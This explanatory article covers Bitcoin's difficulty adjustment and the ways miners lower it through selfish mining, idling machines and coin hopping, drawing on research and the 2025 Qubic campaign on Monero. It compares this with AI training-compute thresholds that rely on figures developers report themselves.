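# Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment and the gaming of AI compute thresholds

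## Background: mining difficulty and AI compute thresholds

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on a network of computers with no central operator. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to add entries to the currency's public record, and the winner of each round earns new bitcoins. About every two weeks, the network's software resets how hard the competition is, based on an estimate of how much computing the miners have been using. This reset is called the difficulty adjustment. Researchers have shown that some miners can earn more by wasting part of their computing, because the waste lowers the estimate, which makes the competition easier.

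Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also refer to an amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on the developers for that number. Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment and the AI Act's threshold have very different purposes, but each depends on a figure that stands in for the computing itself, and the people it affects can influence that figure.

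### What a miner does

Bitcoin records transactions in a chain of blocks. Each block is a batch of transactions with a short header, which contains a digital fingerprint of the previous block's header, so nobody can alter an old block without redoing every later one. To add a block, a miner puts its header through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into what looks like a random number. If the number falls below a set target, the block is valid. Otherwise, the miner changes a detail in the header and tries again. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, treats each try as an independent random event, so a miner who has failed for three months is no closer to success than on the first day.

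Hash power is the rate at which a miner, or the whole network, makes these guesses. Difficulty sets how many guesses a valid block takes on average, which is the difficulty multiplied by 2^32 (about 4.3 billion). On 27 November 2026 difficulty stood at 145.09 trillion, according to *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), a bulletin from BTC Mining Markets, a data firm that runs its own Bitcoin node (a computer that stores and checks the full chain). A block therefore took about 6 × 10^23 guesses on average. The network was making about 10^21 guesses a second, enough to produce one block every ten minutes.

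A miner who finds a valid block collects the block reward, provided the block stays on the chain. The reward consists of a subsidy, currently 3.125 newly created bitcoins, and the fees that users attach to their transactions, which added well under 1% to the subsidy in late November 2026. Sometimes two miners find competing blocks at nearly the same moment. *Block Chain*, a guide in Bitcoin's developer documentation, explains that the next block then attaches to only one of the two, and the nodes drop the other. Bitcoin's developers call the dropped block a stale block, and its miner earns nothing despite having done all the work that a block requires.

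### Pools and shares

A miner who works alone has a very uneven income. In Rosenfeld's example from 2011, a machine making a billion guesses a second had a 1.18% chance of earning anything on a given day, and its owner would wait about three months for a first reward. At the difficulty of late November 2026, even a miner making 10^15 guesses a second, roughly a millionth of the network's total, would wait almost twenty years on average.

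Most people cannot run a business that way, so miners join a mining pool. The pool's operator collects the rewards for all blocks that members find, usually takes a fee, and divides the rest according to the work each member did. Apart from the fee, a member earns the same on average as from mining alone. Pooling lowers the variance, the usual measure of how widely results scatter around their average. A member who supplies a tenth of a pool's hash power has a tenth of the variance of a solo miner with the same machines, so pooling helps small miners most.

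The operator cannot inspect its members' machines, so it measures their work by the shares they send in. A share is a header whose hash meets an easier target chosen by the pool but is usually not low enough for a valid block. According to *Mining*, another guide in the developer documentation, if the pool's target is 100 times easier than the network's, members send in an average of 100 shares for each valid block among them. The pool can therefore pay a hundredth of a reward per share, or about 0.031 bitcoins with a subsidy of 3.125 bitcoins. Real pools use much easier targets so that even small members send in shares regularly.

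Shares are good evidence that a member is making guesses. Nobody can produce them without making the same guesses that might produce a block, and over time their number is proportional to the member's hash power. They are weaker evidence of what the pool earns from that member. Occasionally a share also meets the network's target, and that one share brings in the whole reward. Yet Bitcoin Optech, a group that documents Bitcoin technology, notes that under pay-per-share, the simplest payment scheme, the member who finds it receives the same amount as for any other share. The pool's operator pays for every share whether or not the pool finds blocks, and so bears the loss in a bad week. Under other schemes, the pool pays members only when it finds a block, so the members bear the loss.

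### The difficulty adjustment

Bitcoin is designed to produce one block every ten minutes on average. A fixed difficulty would not keep that pace for long, because miners buy faster machines and leave when mining becomes unprofitable. The software therefore adjusts the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks. Each such period, called an epoch, lasts exactly two weeks at the intended pace.

For the reset, the software would ideally know the network's hash power. It has no way to measure it. Miners do not declare their machines, and a failed guess leaves no trace on the chain. The chain contains only valid blocks, each with a time that its miner wrote into the header. From these the software proceeds as follows:

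1. It subtracts the time in the epoch's first block from the time in its last block, which gives the actual duration.
2. It divides the target duration of 14 days by the actual duration.
3. If the result is above 4 it uses 4, and if the result is below ¼ it uses ¼.
4. It multiplies the old difficulty by this ratio.

In one line, leaving aside the limit in step 3, which *Unstable Throughput* (2020) includes in its version of the formula:

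new difficulty = old difficulty × (target time ÷ actual time)

No person or committee takes part. The calculation sits in a short function in Bitcoin Core's *pow.cpp*, a file in the network's main software, and every node applies it and rejects blocks that fall short of the new difficulty. (An old programming slip means that the software times 2,015 intervals between blocks and not 2,016, which skews the result very slightly.)

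The difficulty formula is derived from an estimate of hash power, although hash power does not appear in it. *Analysis of Difficulty Control in Bitcoin and Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2018) derives the formula in two steps. The first step estimates the hash power during an epoch by dividing the number of guesses that 2,016 blocks need on average at the old difficulty by the time the blocks actually took. The second step sets the new difficulty so that the same hash power would need ten minutes per block. When the steps are combined, the estimate cancels out and only the times remain. The derivation assumes that hash power will stay the same in the next epoch. If miners change their behavior at every reset, that assumption fails each time, and epochs may never last 14 days.

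Because each guess is random, the time it takes to mine 2,016 blocks typically differs from its average by about 2%, even if hash power never changes. A difficulty reset of 1% or 2% may therefore be due to chance alone.

For example, if a tenth of the hash power stops at the start of an epoch, difficulty stays the same until the next reset. The remaining miners guess at nine tenths of the earlier rate, so they find a block every 11.1 minutes, and the epoch takes 14 ÷ 0.9 = 15.6 days. At the reset, the software multiplies difficulty by 14 ÷ 15.6 = 0.9, and blocks again arrive every ten minutes.

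Miners who kept mining earn more once the difficulty falls. A miner with 1% of the original hash power found 1.44 blocks a day on average before the other machines stopped. During the slow epoch this miner still finds 1.44 a day, because neither its machines nor the difficulty has changed. After the reset it finds 1.6 a day, 11% more, with the same machines and electricity bill, because it now finds some of the blocks that the stopped machines would have found.

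Something close to this example happened in autumn 2026. The epoch that ended on 14 November took 15.4 days, and difficulty fell by 9.13%, far more than luck would normally produce. The next epoch took 13.0 days, and difficulty rose by 7.61%. BTC Mining Markets also records that bitcoin's price dropped from $81,287 to $64,115 during the slow epoch. A fall that large gives miners with expensive electricity a good reason to switch off. This is a plausible explanation for the slow epoch, but block times alone can't confirm or refute it.

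This is a general limit of the method. In the worked example, the machines behind the missing tenth may have broken down, or their owners may have sold them or moved them to another currency. The machines may also be running at full power while their owners withhold the valid blocks they find. In every case, the chain gains nine blocks in the time it would have gained ten, the epoch takes 15.6 days, and difficulty falls by 10%. *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) makes the reason explicit in its formal version of the rule, which times only blocks that end up on the longest chain. Any other block adds nothing to the count, however much computing went into it.

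Other evidence is needed to explain why hash power changes. For instance, it dropped visibly in mid-2021, and Cook (2026), in *bitcoin mining difficulty*, attributes the drop to China's crackdown on mining, which was public knowledge. If the same number of machines had gone offline by private agreement, the software would have reset difficulty in the same way.

### Training compute and thresholds

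The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training a model means running data through it and adjusting the parameters step by step, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

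Training compute is a total number of operations, whereas hash power is the number of hashes computed per second. Totals and rates are easy to confuse because chip makers advertise operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its advertised speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or about a quarter as many chips a month. In practice it takes longer, because chips do not reach their advertised speed during training.

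A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has additional duties. The best-known example is the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP; others differ in what they count and what they require. The rationale is that more training compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also practical for regulators to use because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler nevertheless call it a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for risk, and recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

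They also count resistance to evasion among its strengths. For a given model design and training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold gets a less capable model, which is probably also less dangerous. This argument is sound only when design and method are held fixed, because better methods reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

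The figure's reliability depends mainly on the developer. Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute. When the research group Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, some developers had published too little for a direct calculation, so it inferred their language models' compute from scores on standard tests.

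### Resource, reading, rule and stakes

Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment and an AI compute threshold are less alike than they first appear. Four points of comparison show the differences: the resource the rule is meant to track, the figure it actually acts on (the "reading"), what it does with that reading, and what participants gain or lose as a result.

| | Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment | Threshold on training compute |
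|---|---|---|
| Resource | The network's hash power | The operations used to train a model |
| Reading | The time that 2,016 blocks took | The total that the developer reports |
| Rule | Multiply difficulty by target time ÷ actual time | Apply extra duties above a set total |
| Stakes | After a slow epoch, each machine earns more | Below the line, a developer avoids the duties but may have a weaker model |

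Bitcoin's software estimates mining effort from the blocks on the chain, leaving out effort that yields no such block. Useless computing therefore tends to lower the estimate. An AI compute threshold instead applies to a direct count of training operations, so if a developer performs a billion useless operations during training, an accurate count rises by a billion.

Unlike Bitcoin's difficulty, the AI Act's threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until an authority changes it. The Act allows such changes but, as Ansari points out, contains no formula for them. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By mid-2026, the largest training run it knew of, for Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the Act's threshold.

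Bitcoin uses a feedback rule that calculates the mining difficulty for each period from how quickly blocks arrived in the last. *Radium* (2020), which proposes a different method of setting difficulty, describes the existing methods as feedback controllers, the engineering term for devices such as thermostats that measure a result and correct for it. Bitcoin's feedback loop is unusually direct because, as *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018) observes, the adjustment is based on block arrivals and changes the rate at which blocks arrive.

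Under a fixed threshold, a low compute reading can help only the developer being measured, and only if it puts that developer below the threshold instead of above it. The threshold stays where it is, so competitors' duties don't change. Under a feedback rule like Bitcoin's, a low reading changes later terms for everyone, so a miner can accept a loss in one epoch to make mining easier in later ones. Some proposals for AI would replace the fixed threshold with a frontier-connected one, set relative to the largest training run so far, which would move when a developer surpassed that run. How closely this resembles Bitcoin's loop depends on how the threshold moves and who benefits when it does.

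Participants can bring a reading down in different ways. The first is wasted work, meaning computing that is done, or could be done, but adds nothing to what the rule measures. Examples include withheld blocks and the idle capacity of a miner who switches machines off for an epoch. The clock readings are all correct, so an epoch recorded as 15.6 days did take 15.6 days. The error enters only when the software infers hash power from the duration. The miner also gives up blocks that honest mining would have brought in.

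The other possibility is to falsify the reading. Miners write the block times themselves, and Bitcoin Optech's *Time warp* describes how a group with most of the hash power could enter false times to make a fast epoch look slow. The group would not have to give up any blocks. Similarly, a developer could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and report 9 × 10^24. The remedies for the two problems have little in common. Better records and inspections can expose a false figure, but they don't help against waste if every recorded figure is true.

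A developer could almost certainly misreport its training compute, because regulators rely on the developer's word. It is much less clear whether a developer could gain by wasting compute. Wasting compute is profitable in Bitcoin because the difficulty adjustment doesn't count the wasted work, it lowers the difficulty in response, and the miner who wasted the work recovers enough of the benefit to make a profit. The question is whether any AI compute rule, in force or proposed, meets similar conditions.

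## Selfish mining: wasting one's own blocks to waste more of the rivals'

Bitcoin is designed for miners who publish each block as soon as they find it. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a miner with enough hash power can earn more by keeping some blocks secret for a while, which they called selfish mining. The delay causes the network to discard blocks from both sides, but a larger proportion of the rivals' blocks. Discarded blocks are wasted work, since the difficulty adjustment doesn't count them.

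### How the strategy works

Selfish mining exploits two rules that miners follow when the chain splits into two branches. Miners work on the longer branch and drop the blocks on the other. If the branches are equally long, each miner works on the one it heard of first.

A selfish miner, usually a pool, keeps a newly found block private and starts mining on top of it. Everyone else continues from the last public block, unaware that it is out of date. What happens next depends on who finds the following block:

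- If the selfish miner finds it, the private branch is two blocks ahead. The selfish miner carries on in secret until the others have cut the lead to one block, and then publishes the whole branch. The network switches to this longer branch and discards whatever the others found in the meantime.
- If another miner finds it, the two sides are level. The selfish miner publishes its block at once, and the next block found anywhere decides which branch survives.

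The selfish miner risks losing a block only in a tie, so its prospects depend on α, its fraction of the network's hash power, and γ, the fraction of the remaining hash power that works on its block during a tie. *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* (2025), a post from a Bitcoin developers' forum, attributes γ to the selfish miner's ability to learn of a rival's block early and get its own block to other miners first. γ ranges from 0, where all other miners work on the rival's block, to 1, where they all work on the selfish miner's block and the tie carries no risk.

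Eyal and Sirer found that a selfish miner with less than half of the hash power gets more than its fair share of the blocks on the chain when

α > (1 − γ) ÷ (3 − 2γ)

With γ = 0 the right-hand side is 1/3, so the miner needs more than a third of the network's hash power. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.5 ÷ 2, or a quarter. With γ = 1 it is zero, and a miner of any size would benefit.

Eyal and Sirer feared that γ could come close to 1, because a pool could scatter cheap nodes across the network that did no mining but spotted rival blocks early and spread the pool's own. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would hold γ at one half and the threshold at a quarter. Some pools already had more than a quarter of the hash power, so Eyal and Sirer still considered the danger imminent. They also calculated that once a selfish pool is above the threshold, each member earns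 more as the pool grows, and they expected miners to join until the pool had a majority.

Suppose a pool has 40% of the hash power and γ is 0. If the pool turns selfish at the start of an epoch and total hash power stays the same, the formulas in Eyal and Sirer's paper and in Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's *On profitability of selfish mining* (2018) give the following averages.

| | Selfish pool | All other miners |
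|---|---|---|
| Share of hash power | 40% | 60% |
| Blocks found in the first epoch | 1,144 | 1,716 |
| Of these, discarded | 169 | 675 |
| Of these, kept on the chain | 975 | 1,041 |
| Blocks kept in two weeks after the reset | 975 | 1,041 |
| Blocks kept in two weeks if everyone mines honestly | 806 | 1,210 |

The pool loses 15% of its blocks and the other miners lose 39% of theirs, so the pool supplies 48% of the chain with 40% of the machines. The first epoch takes 19.9 days instead of 14, because the miners have to find 2,860 blocks to add 2,016 to the chain.

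### Why the profit comes from the adjustment

Selfish mining increased the pool's share of the chain but not yet its income. Over those 19.9 days, the pool earned 975 rewards, compared with the 1,144 it would have earned by mining honestly. Its share rose only because the other miners lost a larger fraction of their rewards.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that this is true in general. As long as difficulty stays the same, no way of withholding blocks earns more per day than honest mining. The number of blocks a miner finds depends on how many guesses it makes and on the difficulty, and secrecy affects neither. Each block pays at most one reward, and only if it stays on the chain. Withholding can therefore lose rewards but can't create any. It doesn't save electricity either, since the machines run at full speed throughout. (The proof covers miners who earn only from their own blocks. A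 miner who withholds blocks from a pool is also paid for shares, and a later section deals with that case.)

The pool starts to gain when the difficulty resets. Because the last 2,016 blocks took 19.9 days instead of 14, the software lowers difficulty by 30%, as it would if hash power had dropped, even though no machine has stopped. The chain then grows by 2,016 blocks every two weeks again, and the pool's 48% share earns it 975 rewards in that time, compared with 806 from honest mining. Eyal and Sirer relied on this adjustment when they treated a larger share of blocks as a larger income, but they did not calculate what the pool loses before the reset. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco concluded that selfish mining is an attack on the difficulty adjustment.

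*Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) also traces selfish mining's extra revenue to the difficulty adjustment, and *The mathematics of Bitcoin* (2020) calls the difficulty formula the protocol's Achilles' heel.

### The profit lag

The pool in the example falls 169 blocks behind in the first epoch and then gains 169 every two weeks, so it breaks even after about 34 days. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco found that when γ is 0.5, the shortest possible time to break even is 23.8 days, for a miner with about 43% of the hash power. A miner with 10% and a γ of 0.9 would wait ten weeks, and one with 1% and a γ of 0.99 would wait nearly two years.

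In *Profit lag and alternate network mining*, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020) named this delay the profit lag, defined as the time after which a strategy stays ahead of honest mining for good. They believe it explains why nobody had used selfish mining on Bitcoin. A miner would have to accept several weeks of losses and trust that conditions would not change in the meantime. Yet the lower difficulty would attract new miners, who would push it back up. They add that a miner large enough to try selfish mining might find it easier to acquire a majority of the hash power, which would allow it to spend the same coins twice.

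Doger and Ulukus think the delay is a smaller obstacle than many assume. They calculate a profit lag of less than eight weeks over a wide range of α and γ. Eight weeks of reduced income is a serious cost for a business with large electricity bills, but a big pool could survive it. They also examine refined versions of the strategy, in which the miner chooses more carefully when to give up a private branch. These earn more after the reset but discard more blocks before it, which lengthens the wait.

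Some researchers have tried to soften the initial loss with intermittent selfish mining, in which the miner is selfish in one epoch and honest in the next. The selfish epoch lowers difficulty, and in the honest epoch the miner benefits without discarding any blocks. The miner can be ahead at the end of each pair of epochs. But the honest epoch is short, so difficulty goes back up, and the next selfish epoch starts with a new loss. As Grunspan and Pérez-Marco pointed out, the miner's balance can therefore fall below zero again after turning positive.

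A later version, smart intermittent selfish mining, switches between selfish and honest mining halfway through each epoch, so every epoch after the first has the same mix and lasts two weeks. The initial loss and the later gain are both half as large. Doger and Ulukus found little advantage in either version. For many values of α and γ, continuous selfish mining overtakes intermittent selfish mining within five weeks. Where intermittent mining becomes profitable first, it stays ahead for at most about two more weeks.

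In the table, the honest miners' output falls from 1,210 blocks every two weeks to 1,041. Those with thin margins would have to leave unless the coin's price rose or mining became cheaper. In their long-term analysis, Doger and Ulukus therefore assume that the remaining honest miners just cover their costs, and compare the selfish miner's return with that of the honest miners. With 40% of the hash power and a γ of 0.5, a miner using a refined version of the strategy gets 41% more than its fair share of blocks. Because the honest miners' share has shrunk, it earns 95% more than they do for the same expense.

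The 40% is the miner's share of hash power after the others have adjusted, and Doger and Ulukus do not try to predict how many would leave. Their method can rank strategies that end with the same share, and by that comparison continuous selfish mining beats both intermittent versions. It can't be used to predict what a miner who has 40% today would eventually earn from selfish mining.

### Counting the discarded blocks

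If the low reading is the source of the profit, a better reading should remove it. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proposed in 2018 that the difficulty formula count discarded blocks as well:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (2,016 + discarded blocks) × 10 minutes ÷ actual time

In the example, the miners found 2,860 blocks in 19.9 days, or one every ten minutes, so the formula leaves difficulty unchanged. The pool would go on indefinitely earning 975 rewards in a period when honest mining would have earned it 1,144.

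The software would need a record of the discarded blocks. Miners could report a discarded block by including its header in a new block. The header is enough, because its hash proves that somebody did the work. When two blocks tied, nodes would choose the one with more reports, to encourage miners to report.

A selfish miner wouldn't gain by hiding its own discarded blocks, provided the honest miners report theirs. Under the new formula, counted blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, so a miner's income depends on its share of the count. If the pool in the example hid its 169 discarded blocks, the count would be 2,691. The pool's 975 rewards would be 36% of that, still below the 40% it would earn honestly. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2022) proved in *Block withholding resilience* that honest mining is the best strategy under such a formula, whatever the value of γ. The result still holds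 if the network pays a reduced reward for discarded blocks, which would give miners another reason to report them.

Bitcoin has not adopted the change, but Ethereum, which then relied on mining, adopted a similar rule in 2017 and began to count certain discarded blocks, known as uncles. Its sister currency Ethereum Classic did not, and Grunspan and Pérez-Marco considered it more vulnerable to selfish mining for that reason.

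These results give two separate ways to make this kind of waste unprofitable. Difficulty could be set without using the measured work, so that a low measurement would gain miners nothing, or the measurement could include all the work, so that discarding blocks would not lower it.

Doger and Ulukus doubt that a complete count would settle the matter. The proof compares the selfish miner's income with what it would earn by mining honestly, and it assumes total hash power stays constant, even though miners can leave. Under the corrected formula, the pool in the example earns 15% less than before, while the others earn 39% less. If the others can't cover their costs and quit, the pool's share of the network grows. If prices and costs adjust until the remaining honest miners break even, the pool is more profitable than they are.

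The objection is valid, but it describes a different kind of attack. Under the present formula, a selfish miner above the threshold begins to recover its loss after the next reset, even if no rivals quit. Under the corrected formula, the miner would have to lose money until its rivals gave up, as a company does when it sells below cost to drive out competitors. How long that would take depends on the rivals' finances, which the difficulty formula can't control.

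### Qubic's campaign on Monero

For more than a decade, until August 2025, the evidence on selfish mining was almost entirely theoretical. That month Qubic, a blockchain network that pays its members for computing, directed much of their computing power at Monero, a privacy-focused currency that aims for a block every two minutes. Qubic announced a "51% takeover" and said it was demonstrating selfish mining.

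On 12 August, Qubic's campaign replaced six consecutive blocks on Monero's chain, and the network discarded 60 blocks within 24 hours, according to Coinspeaker's *Monero Goes 36 Hours Safe After Qubic Selfish Mining Attacks*. Many exchanges reportedly stopped accepting Monero deposits. Coin Metrics' *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* notes that smaller networks are more exposed to such disruption because a newcomer needs less hardware to gain a large share of the mining power.

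The most detailed study is Lee and Kim's *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025). They first had to identify Qubic's blocks, since Monero conceals who receives each reward. They collected blocks from their own node and from public ones, recorded the jobs Qubic's pool sent to its miners, and obtained records from Monero users who had been monitoring Qubic's traffic. They checked the results against keys Qubic released each week, which reveal the rewards paid to its addresses. Of 58,944 blocks found between August and mid-October, they attributed 13,782 to Qubic.

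Qubic's share averaged 23.4%. It came near or slightly above 50% in a few single hours, but never over a whole day or week. Lee and Kim identified ten periods when Qubic was probably mining selfishly, each a stretch of several hours with at least two discarded blocks an hour. Qubic's share averaged 28.3% in these periods. They also estimated from the ties that γ was close to zero, because Qubic's blocks tended to reach other nodes after the competing ones.

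With γ near zero, the threshold is a third, so Eyal and Sirer's model predicts that Qubic, with 28.3% of the hash power, would get only 24.6% of the chain. It actually got 25.8%. Results varied a good deal between periods. In one, Qubic had an estimated 35% of the hash power and supplied 38% of the chain, as the model predicts above the threshold. In another, it had 38% and supplied only 28%. During that period, its miners several times produced two competing blocks on top of the same earlier one, which wastes work without hurting anybody else. Lee and Kim suspect a fault in how Qubic coordinated its miners.

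Lee and Kim also used the campaign to test the difficulty effect. Monero continually updates difficulty from a moving window of recent blocks, so difficulty falls much sooner after selfish mining begins than it does on Bitcoin. This makes alternating between selfish and honest mining more attractive. They calculated what difficulty would have been if the chain had grown at its normal pace during the ten periods. Compared with that baseline, the lower difficulty gave Qubic about 462 more blocks in the gaps that followed those periods, an increase of 6.3%.

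Whether this made up for the lost blocks depends partly on the baseline. In the ten periods, Qubic earned 411 fewer blocks than honest mining would have brought at Monero's intended pace. A gain of 462 blocks would slightly outweigh that loss. But when Lee and Kim apply the same baseline to the gaps, Qubic is 49 blocks short there too, even with the easier difficulty. Over periods and gaps together, it earned 11,045 blocks against an expected 11,505, a shortfall of 4.0%. By either measure, the campaign brought no substantial mining profit. It does confirm that discarded blocks lower difficulty on a live network, and that the miner who causes this gets part of the benefit. It provides much less evidence about a miner who stays well above the threshold, because Qubic did so only briefly.

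A second analysis, Deshe's *The Qubic Minority Report*, reached similar conclusions about Qubic's size. Deshe verified that 250 (36%) of the 699 blocks on the chain from noon on 11 August to noon on 12 August paid a Qubic wallet. Assuming that Qubic followed Eyal and Sirer's strategy, Deshe estimated its real share of the hash power at 28% or more and judged a majority implausible. Deshe also noticed that Monero's difficulty became much more erratic from 16 July, over two weeks before the announced start, and took this as a sign of earlier tests. The Qubic community paid for the report, as Deshe disclosed, but its main finding contradicts Qubic's claim of a takeover.

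Qubic may not have needed to profit from mining. It said that it sold the Monero it earned to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to its miners, and it may also have benefited from the publicity. Lee and Kim also consider whether it hoped to gain by damaging confidence in Monero. Market prices show neither a lasting rise in Qubic's token nor lasting damage to Monero. Between 1 August and 17 October, the price of Qubic's token fell by 43.2% and Monero's by 1.0%.

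## Switching machines off or moving them to another coin

Selfish mining wastes blocks that the miner has already found, but a miner can also lower the difficulty without finding any. It switches its machines off for an epoch, or uses them to mine another currency, and returns once Bitcoin has become easier to mine. This breaks no rule of the protocol, and the software correctly measures the fall in hash power. But the new difficulty is right only if the missing machines stay away.

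The correction that Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proposed against selfish mining doesn't help here, because it adds discarded blocks to the count and an absent miner produces none.

### Mining every second epoch

*Mind the Mining* (Goren and Spiegelman, 2019) describes a strategy called smart mining, in which a miner stays idle for one epoch, mines at full power in the next, and repeats. Suppose the miner has 20% of the network's hash power. While it is idle, the epoch takes 14 ÷ 0.8 = 17.5 days, and the software then lowers difficulty by 20%. When the miner returns, the whole network mines at the lower difficulty, so the epoch takes 14 × 0.8 = 11.2 days. Difficulty then returns to its old level.

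| | Idle epoch | Mining epoch | Both epochs | Same 28.7 days if everyone mines throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 17.5 | 11.2 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Blocks found by the smart miner | 0 | 403 | 403 | 827 |
| Its blocks per running day | – | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.8 |
| Blocks found by a steady miner with 1% | 25.2 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 41.3 |

The smart miner earns 25% more on each day its machines run, but they run on only 11.2 days out of 28.7. It therefore earns the equivalent of 14 days' normal income instead of 28.7, a loss of 14.7 days' income, or about half. In return, it saves 17.5 days of running costs, mainly electricity. It gains overall only if a day's running costs exceed 84% of a day's normal income (14.7 ÷ 17.5).

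Goren and Spiegelman express the condition in terms of fixed costs, which a miner pays whether or not its machines run. They assume that competition has reduced mining profits to almost nothing, so that costs equal income. Smart mining then beats steady mining when

α × (1 − α) > fixed costs ÷ total costs

With α = 0.2, fixed costs must be below 16% of the total, which is the same condition as the 84% above. A miner with 12% of the hash power could gain if its fixed costs were 10% of the total. These miners are much smaller than selfish mining usually requires, but the limit on fixed costs is strict. Salaries continue during an idle epoch, and machines that will soon be out of date keep losing value. A miner that counts these costs in full may find that idling is rarely profitable.

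Thin profit margins make the strategy more attractive. *Profit from Two Bitcoin Mining Tactics* (2020) gives an example in which mining a block costs 11.5 bitcoins, when the subsidy was 12.5. If a pool shuts down a tenth of the network's hash power for an epoch, the cost falls to 10.35 bitcoins in the next one. The margin between cost and subsidy rises from 1 bitcoin to 2.15, although difficulty falls by only 10%.

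A miner can also idle only some of its machines, which Goren and Spiegelman call smarter mining. The machines that keep running lose nothing in the slow epoch and earn more in the next, so the miner only has to recover the loss from the idle ones. This makes the strategy profitable for smaller miners and for miners with higher fixed costs.

Steady miners benefit too. In the table, the miner with 1% finds about 10% more blocks without switching anything off. Unlike selfish mining, smart mining doesn't take rewards from rivals, so they lack that reason to resist it. The main harm is to the network's security. While a fifth of the hash power is idle, an attacker needs only about 41% of the usual total for a majority of what is still running. Goren and Spiegelman argue that newcomers would make this worse by mining only in the easy epochs, which would raise the difficulty of the slow ones and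 drive other miners out of them.

### Would all miners do this?

Fiat, Karlin and colleagues studied what happens when every miner chooses its hash power strategically in *Energy Equilibria in Proof-of-Work Mining* (2019). They looked for equilibria, in which no miner could do better by changing only its own behavior.

Their simplest game has two identical miners and two epochs. If electricity costs less than half of the reward at the starting difficulty, both miners run at full speed. If it costs more, both hold back in the first epoch to make mining easier in the second. When electricity costs 90% of the reward, each miner uses about half of its capacity, according to their formula. They cite estimates that energy costs were above 90% of mining revenue at the time.

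Miners have an incentive to hold back because a Bitcoin epoch pays out the same number of new coins however much computing they do. If they could all agree to do very little, difficulty would fall and they would keep almost the whole reward as profit, but competition prevents this. Fiat and colleagues calculate that ten equal miners who each choose a constant level of effort would each make a profit of 1% of the reward, compared with nearly 10% under a binding agreement.

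When miners can change their effort between epochs, steady mining is not an equilibrium if there are enough miners. In the proof, a small miner stops in every other epoch and runs far more machines in the rest. If it can raise its hash power to about a third of everyone else's combined, 23 miners are enough to rule out the steady equilibrium. In any remaining equilibrium, miners quit and restart, but there may be no equilibrium.

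This is weaker evidence about real miners than it may appear, because the small miner needs a large stock of machines that it normally leaves unused. Fiat and colleagues also calculate that when energy costs are high, the best response to rivals who mine steadily is to mine in every second epoch with 1.4 times their combined hash power. A miner that large would have a majority and could rewrite the chain. The calculation depends on a conjecture that they tested numerically but could not prove.

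A smoother difficulty rule, based on several past epochs, might produce steadier behavior. Miners also leave machines idle for reasons other than difficulty. *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* (2026) examines miners who wait for rewards to build up before they start work on a block. Even if lowering the difficulty keeps blocks on schedule, some of the network's computing power can remain unused.

### Coin hopping

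A miner that moves its machines to another coin keeps earning during the slow epoch. Bitcoin's specialized machines can mine only coins that use the same hash function. *Using Economic Risk to Model Miner Hash Rate Allocation in Cryptocurrencies* (2018) found eight such coins among the fifty largest. Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, which split off from Bitcoin in 2017, made up 99% of the market value of coins with this hash function.

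Meshkov, Chepurnoy and Jansen (2017), in *Revisiting Difficulty Control for Blockchain Systems*, named the strategy coin hopping. In their model, two equally profitable coins both use Bitcoin's difficulty rule, and the hopper changes coins at every reset. The coin it left becomes easier to mine, so it returns to that coin an epoch later while the other one becomes easier in turn. Its extra reward per epoch, as a fraction of all the rewards in that epoch, is

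p² ÷ (1 + p)

where p is the hopper's hash power divided by that of the loyal miners on one coin. A hopper with 20% of a coin's hash power when present has a p of 0.25, so it gains 5% of the epoch's rewards, or about 101 blocks on top of 403. Blocks on both coins take 10 minutes 15 seconds on average.

Meshkov and colleagues also tested a rule that fits a straight line to the difficulties of the last four epochs. For a slightly smaller hopper, it reduced the average delay from 10 seconds to 5, and they concluded that the hopper's profit would also halve.

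Grunspan and Pérez-Marco analyze a miner that alternates between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash. They assume that both coins pay equally well at the start and that the miner's arrival doesn't change what Bitcoin Cash pays. Under these assumptions, the miner earns its normal income during the slow epoch and extra income after the reset, so unlike a selfish miner, it has no initial loss to recover. With α = 0.2, it earns 9.8% more than it would by staying on Bitcoin.

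They conclude that hopping always earns more than selfish mining, but their proof leaves out a factor of α from the hopper's income. Doger and Ulukus find that which strategy earns more depends on the miner's hash power and γ. Hopping earns more for a miner with 10% of the hash power and a γ of 0.9. For a miner with 40% and a γ of 0.4, selfish mining overtakes hopping after about eight weeks.

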